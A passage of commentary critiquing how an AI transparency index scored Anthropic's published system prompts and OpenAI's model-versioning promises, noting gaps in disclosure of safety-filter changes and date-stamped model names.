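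The system prompt indicator has a similar weakness. Anthropic must have received the point, because it scored 100% on the group of four indicators that includes it. But the Claude app prompts it published at the time left out the instructions for tools, so the scorers either accepted incomplete prompts or counted another product. Companies can get credit for describing their safety filters in general terms, and the index has no indicator for whether they announce changes to those filters.

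OpenAI's entry on versioning cites an old blog post that promises each fixed version is stable, "meaning that we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Taken literally, this unusually broad promise covers filters and serving software as well as weights, so it goes further than Anthropic's. It is hard to reconcile with the unexplained shift in Himmelreich's trolley-problem experiment, which used a fixed GPT-4o snapshot, but OpenAI may have meant only deliberate changes to the model itself. The policy that earned the point also included date-stamped names, which GPT-6 Astra does not have.
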